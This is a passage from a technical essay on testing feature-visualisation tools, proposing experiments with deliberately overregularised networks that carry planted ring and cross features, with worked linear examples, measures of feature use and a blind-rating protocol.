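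A tool can do well in one of these tests and badly in another. In the published examples, the plain gradient had a correlation of 0.98 with the network's growing reliance on the trigger, but −0.88 when the network was fixed and the trigger became more complete. The negative correlation may occur because the output levels off once enough of the trigger is visible, so the gradient becomes small.

He and colleagues also ran the usual deletion test, which removes the highest-scoring pixels and measures the drop in the output. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, removing random pixels lowered the output more than removing the pixels chosen by most of the methods. A detector classed 64% of the resulting images as unlike the training data, compared with 10% of the originals. Their own tests avoid most of this problem because the training images include the trigger. But those tests use correlation, which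 ignores the size of the effect. A map whose coverage of the trigger ranges from 1% to 5% can have the same correlation as one whose coverage ranges from 0% to 100%. Two quantities can also be correlated simply because both rise during training.

### Between a random network and a fully trained one

Planting a feature makes it available to the network but doesn't guarantee that the network relies on it alone. Let $b$ be $+1$ for sky and $-1$ for bamboo, let $a$ be $+1$ for a bird and $-1$ for a dog, and let either be 0 when that part is missing. A network that computes $2b+a$, where a positive score means "bird", is always right on backgrounds alone and on animals alone. For a bird in front of bamboo, it outputs "dog". Testing it only on backgrounds would suggest that the background is the whole explanation, although a third of the score on an ordinary picture comes from the animal. The experimenter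 has to change each part separately and record the score as well as whether the answer is right.

In a fully trained network, many features besides the planted ones may contribute, and a random network has no learned features to find. An overregularised network could provide cases in between. Suppose an experimenter plants the three features from the linear theory, each tied to a different output, and trains two-layer linear networks on plenty of data. The networks then use the second-strongest feature at $\lambda=1$ but not at $\lambda=3$, even though the test pictures still contain it. A tool that marks this feature at $\lambda=3$ gives a false positive, and one that misses it at $\lambda=1$ gives a false negative. Randomising the weights can't test for these two errors separately, because it erases everything in a layer at once.

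The networks saved by He and colleagues also form a graded series, but most of them haven't finished training. With a penalty, the experimenter can train every network until it stops changing. Separate outputs are important because, with a single output, weight decay would shrink the mixture $2b+a$ without removing the animal.

A test on overregularised networks would not replace the randomisation test. When a two-layer linear network loses a feature, both layers lose it, so a tool that uses only the first layer would still detect the loss. Guided Backprop could therefore pass such a test even though it is almost insensitive to the upper layers.

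## How to build and read a test with an overregularised network

The procedure below is a proposal, pieced together from theory and related experiments. Web searches turned up no study, thesis or post that visualises deliberately overregularised networks to test a tool, though such work may exist. Tagade and Rumbelow of Leap Laboratories tested their method only on ordinary networks, and there is no mention of overregularisation in the documentation for the company's visualisation software, *Leap Interpretability Engine*. The nearest informal precedent is a blog post, *The Art of Regularization* (Greydanus, 2016), which compares the weights of a small model under different regularisers. Under a form of weight noise that Greydanus devised, the weights looked very different from the others, but test accuracy was still 91.5%. Greydanus examined the weights directly and didn't test a tool.

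In an online comment, Rumbelow favours causal tests, in which an experimenter changes something in the network and records the effect. Without such tests, people may mistake an accurate result for a failure of the method if the network represents a concept in a strange, scattered way. The procedure below instead changes the network's input and records the effect.

### A network with two inputs

Suppose a network outputs $2x_1$ and ignores its other input, $x_2$. Its gradient is $(2,0)$. Among inputs of length one, $(1,0)$ gives the highest output, 2. A correct feature visualisation therefore shows only $x_1$.

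Now suppose the tool uses an image prior learned from photographs in which $x_2$ is always 0.9 times $x_1$, and the prior allows only pictures with that ratio. The best picture of length one is then

$$\frac{(1,\;0.9)}{\sqrt{1+0.9^2}}\approx(0.74,\;0.67)$$

The visualisation shows both features at nearly the same strength, although the network uses only $x_1$. Changing the input exposes the error. Setting $x_2$ to zero leaves the output at 1.49, while setting $x_1$ to zero reduces the output to zero.

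The same tool would look perfect on a network that computes $2x_1+1.8x_2$, because that network's gradient points along $(0.74,\,0.67)$ and the picture is correct. The flaw in the prior can't be seen when a network uses both features in the right proportion, but it can be seen when the network has lost $x_2$.

### The steps

1. Make data with two features of known strength, each tied to its own output.
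2. Train networks at a range of penalty strengths, with several random starts at each, until they stop changing.
3. Use the training and test losses to sort them into normal, overregularised and collapsed networks.
4. Change each feature in the input and record how much the outputs change.
5. Write down which features each picture should show.
6. Fix the tool's settings and make the pictures.
7. Ask raters who don't know which network a picture came from to mark the features they see.
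8. Count the errors. A false feature is one that raters see although the network doesn't use it, and a missed feature is one that the network uses but raters don't see.

### The data and the networks

The images could contain a ring in the upper left corner and a cross in the lower right. Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be these two patterns, scaled to length one. Each image is $z_1v_1+z_2v_2$ plus faint noise, where the amounts $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent, with mean zero and unit variance. The targets for the two outputs are $2z_1$ and $z_2$. According to the soft-thresholding formula for two-layer linear networks, each feature's strength falls by $\lambda$, or to zero if it was less than $\lambda$.

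| $\lambda$ | Strength of ring | Strength of cross | Data loss | Type of network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.99 | 0.99 | 0.0001 | normal |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | overregularised, uses both |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.63 | overregularised, uses the ring |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | collapsed |

With plenty of data and no noise in the answers, any penalty raises the loss a little, so "normal" here means the rise is negligible.

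At $\lambda=1.5$ the images still contain crosses, but the hidden units respond only to the ring, and the output for the cross is constant. If the tool limits the length of its pictures, the correct picture of a hidden unit is proportional to its weight vector. At $\lambda=0.5$ that vector typically contains the cross at about 0.58 times the strength of the ring. At $\lambda=1.5$ it contains only the ring or its negative. Pictures of hidden units should therefore change from a mixture to a single pattern as the penalty grows.

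A one-layer network with $\lambda\approx4.2$ makes a useful comparison because it has the same data loss, 1.63, but still uses both features, with strengths of about 0.39 and 0.19. A picture of its second output should show the cross. A tool that only produced vaguer pictures for less accurate networks could not tell the two networks apart.

Once the tool has passed on linear networks, experimenters can repeat the test with tanh units or convolutional layers. The formula is no longer guaranteed to give the right regularisation strengths for these networks, so experimenters need to try more values of $\lambda$, especially near a sudden collapse. In *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Mehta (2019) varied the type and amount of regularisation and recorded feature sparsity alongside test error. Experimenters should likewise record how many units are still active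 at each value of $\lambda$.

Mehta's definition of weight decay multiplies each weight by $1-\lambda$, while the textbook version multiplies it by $1-\eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. At Mehta's learning rate of 0.1 for stochastic gradient descent, a $\lambda$ of 0.001 in the first version has the same effect as 0.01 in the second. Experimenters should report which version they used.

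Each penalty strength needs several networks trained from different random starts, because networks trained on the same task can differ considerably inside. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen measured how strongly two networks' similarity scores for the same pairs of images correlate. The correlation was 0.62 for networks trained to name shapes, 0.41 for networks trained to name textures, and 0.62 for untrained networks. With only one network per penalty strength, an experimenter could mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the penalty.

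### Measuring what each network uses

How well a feature predicts the label doesn't determine whether a network uses it. Hermann and Lampinen also trained five-layer networks on lists of 32 zeros and ones. Half of each list contained an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract, and the other half contained a hard one that requires several layers. The hard feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, but the networks preferred the easy one even when it agreed only 80% of the time. Hermann and Lampinen measured this preference by testing the networks on data in which only one of the two features still predicted the label.

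For the ring and the cross, an experimenter can take a test image $x$ and replace the amount of feature $k$ with the amount from another randomly chosen image. If the result is $x^{(k)}$, the use of that feature by an output $f$ is

$$u_k=\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x^{(k)})-f(x))^2\big]}$$

For a linear output that uses the feature with strength $p$, $u_k$ equals $p$, so the measurements should match the table. The changed images also look like ordinary training images, unlike the unnatural inputs that deletion tests create. In a nonlinear network, the effect of one feature may depend on the other, so the experimenter should also replace both together.

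The thresholds for counting a feature as used or unused need to be set before anyone sees a picture. For example, a feature could count as unused if $u_k$ is below 1% of its value in the normal network and as used if it is above 10%. The error counts would exclude features in between.

Using a decoder instead, a small classifier trained to read a feature from a network's activations, could be misleading because it can find features that the network doesn't use. Hermann and Lampinen could decode colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet. When they trained networks to name one property of an object, such as its shape, the other properties became harder to decode but stayed above chance. These networks had ordinary weight decay of 0.0001, so the numbers may not carry over to an overregularised network.

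Conversely, a network can depend on a feature that accounts for little of its internal activity. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a network to report two features through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network reported both perfectly on new data, but the easy feature explained far more of the variation in its last hidden layer.

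When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the two main directions of variation, the network still classified the easy feature perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one, for which it needed at least four directions to beat chance. They also checked that the network used what they had measured. They calculated the difference between the activations expected with and without a feature, then added or subtracted a multiple of that difference. This flipped the answer for that feature without changing the other answer, and it took a smaller change to flip the answer for the hard feature.

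A network can use two features equally even when one is much stronger in its hidden layer. Suppose the hidden layer contains $10z_1$ and $z_2$, and the output layer multiplies them by 0.1 and 1. The outputs are $z_1$ and $z_2$, so the network uses the ring and the cross equally. But the ring accounts for 100/101, or about 99%, of the variation in the hidden layer. An experimenter who judged use by variation would dismiss the cross and might then count a correct picture of it as a false feature.

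Weight decay penalises this mismatch heavily in a linear network. Carrying the ring with weights of 10 and 0.1 adds 100.01 to the sum of squared weights, while weights of 1 and 1 add only 2. At the best solution, a feature's share of the hidden variation is proportional to its strength, so at $\lambda=0.5$ the ring has 75% and the cross 25%. The overregularised linear network is therefore easier to read than many ordinary networks, and a tool that passes the test on it may still miss faint features in other networks.

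Other regularisers can shift the balance in less predictable ways. Lampinen and colleagues found that the easy feature stayed dominant under dropout with stochastic gradient descent. With Adam and a moderate amount of dropout, the hard feature became slightly dominant by the end of training. Pictures of hidden units could therefore change with the regulariser even if the network's answers stay the same. (Lampinen and colleagues also discuss "feature visualization", but they mean plots of activations, not pictures made by optimisation.)

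### Fixing the settings

Leap Labs' documentation advises users to reduce the penalty on fine detail if images are blurry and to increase it if they are noisy. This makes sense for someone who wants a clear picture of one network, but following it in a test would give each network a different image prior.

An experimenter would also have to choose other settings listed in the documentation, including the starting image, the step size, the number of steps and the size of the random movements. By default, the software starts from a uniform image and takes 1,000 steps of size 0.005. The documentation suggests turning off the random movements when the position of a feature matters, as in brain scans. The same advice applies to the ring and the cross, because large shifts would blur patterns that always appear in the same corner.

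The software can also make pixels transparent where they don't affect the network's prediction. For a network that ignores the cross, the lower right corner should come out transparent, which is a clear expectation to write down before the test.

The experimenter can choose the settings by building a network by hand, with weights set to $v_1$ and $v_2$, and picking the settings whose pictures are closest to those patterns. Tagade and Rumbelow measured closeness with path similarity, which hardly distinguished between the settings. Their five best combinations of settings scored between 0.560 and 0.564, although one allowed rotations of up to 180 degrees and three allowed only 30.

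### Rating the pictures

The experimenter should compare each picture with $v_1$ and $v_2$ numerically as a check. But people normally interpret these pictures by eye, and a numerical comparison may not detect a cross that the tool has drawn in the wrong place. People also often misjudge units even with the help of visualisations, as in the experiments by Zimmermann and colleagues, so the test has to separate the tool's errors from the raters'.

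Mixing in artificial pictures with known contents, such as a ring with a cross at a tenth, a quarter or half of the ring's strength, can show how faint a feature raters can detect. If they overlook most crosses below a quarter, a missed cross at that level is weak evidence about the tool. All the pictures should have the same size and contrast and appear in random order, because smoothness or faint colours could reveal which network had the strongest penalty.

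Both error rates are necessary because a tool that always draws a ring and a cross never misses a feature, but draws a false one for every network that has lost the cross. If raters see a cross for 6 of 20 networks that ignore it and overlook it for 2 of 20 that use it, the false-feature rate is 30% and the missed-feature rate is 10%. If raters also see a cross in about 30% of the pictures from collapsed networks, the image prior is the likely source of the false crosses.

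The number of networks limits the precision of these rates. Fifty pictures of one network aren't independent tests, because they share the same weights. Even if raters find no false features for 20 separately trained networks, the true rate could be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level.

### Other causes of a wrong picture

A sound tool can look worse as the penalty grows, because the penalty shrinks the network's outputs. Suppose the two-input example uses a soft prior that subtracts $(x_2-0.9x_1)^2$ from the output. For the output $2x_1$, the best picture of length one is about $(0.89,\,0.45)$. If weight decay reduces the output to $0.2x_1$, the best picture becomes $(0.77,\,0.64)$. The network still uses only $x_1$, but the unused feature looks stronger because the prior now counts ten times as much relative to the output.

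Dividing each output by its spread over the test data before running the tool removes this effect. A collapsed network's spread is almost zero, so the experimenter should instead divide by the spread from the most strongly penalised network that still works.

An experimenter who chooses hidden units at random could end up mostly with dead ones, which have zero weights and whose pictures show only the prior. The experimenter can identify these beforehand by measuring how much each unit's activation varies over the data. A few should stay in the test as controls, and the others should not count as missed features, because they represent no feature.

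Two networks can also give the same output for every input and still differ inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same skull. Each takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour. Users of the website Picbreeder bred one by repeatedly choosing images they liked from a set of random variations. The researchers gave the other the same architecture and new random weights, then trained it to copy the skull.

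The two skulls look identical. Kumar and colleagues could plot the complete response of every hidden unit, as with Najaf and Ongie's image-fitting networks. In the bred network, symmetrical patterns appeared in the early layers, and different units corresponded to features such as the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the hidden units formed a disorganised patchwork, and the symmetry appeared only at the output. Changing certain single weights in the bred network changed the height of the mouth or made the skull wink, while changes in the trained network distorted the image with no clear pattern.

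One objection is that the trained network might look orderly if combinations of units were plotted instead of single ones. To test this, Kumar and colleagues plotted the main directions of variation and also changed the weights in random directions. The difference between the networks remained, but they judged it by eye. The networks also differ in how they were produced rather than in the strength of a penalty.

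This means that different pictures of hidden units can all be correct. The two skull networks should give the same pictures for their outputs and different ones for their hidden units, so an experimenter should compare the picture of a hidden unit with that unit's own measured response, not with the picture of the corresponding unit in another network. In the ring-and-cross network at $\lambda=0.5$, the mixture in each hidden unit depends on the random start. At $\lambda=1.5$ this ambiguity disappears, because every active unit responds to the ring or its negative.

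### What a failure and a pass are worth

A tool that draws a cross for a network with only a ring left has failed one of the easiest tests available, and there is little reason to expect it to do better when hundreds of features overlap. Passing shows only that the tool works when there is almost nothing to interfere with the result. Even a faulty prior can sometimes give the right picture, as it does for the network that computes $2x_1+1.8x_2$.

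A failure on the simple test can be much stronger evidence than a pass, as some made-up probabilities show. Suppose a tool that is reliable on ordinary networks has a 95% chance of passing, and an unreliable one has a 70% chance. If both kinds are equally common, a pass raises the probability that the tool is reliable from 50% to 58%, and a failure lowers it to 14%.

This argument assumes that unreliable tools often pass and that reliable ones rarely fail. A reliable tool could fail if the test images are too unlike those it was made for. For example, a tool whose prior was trained on photographs of animals may be unable to draw a plain ring. If the tool also fails on the hand-built network, the experimenter learns that it can't handle such images, but not whether it works on photographs. A failure is more serious when the tool draws both patterns correctly for the hand-built network and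 the normal one but still adds the cross at $\lambda=1.5$ after the correction for scale.

A pass is more informative when the task is harder. The experimenter can plant four features instead of two, replace the linear units with nonlinear ones, or lower $\lambda$ until several features have similar strengths, each time measuring again how much the network uses each feature. The point at which the tool starts to report false features or miss real ones would indicate how complicated a network it can handle reliably.
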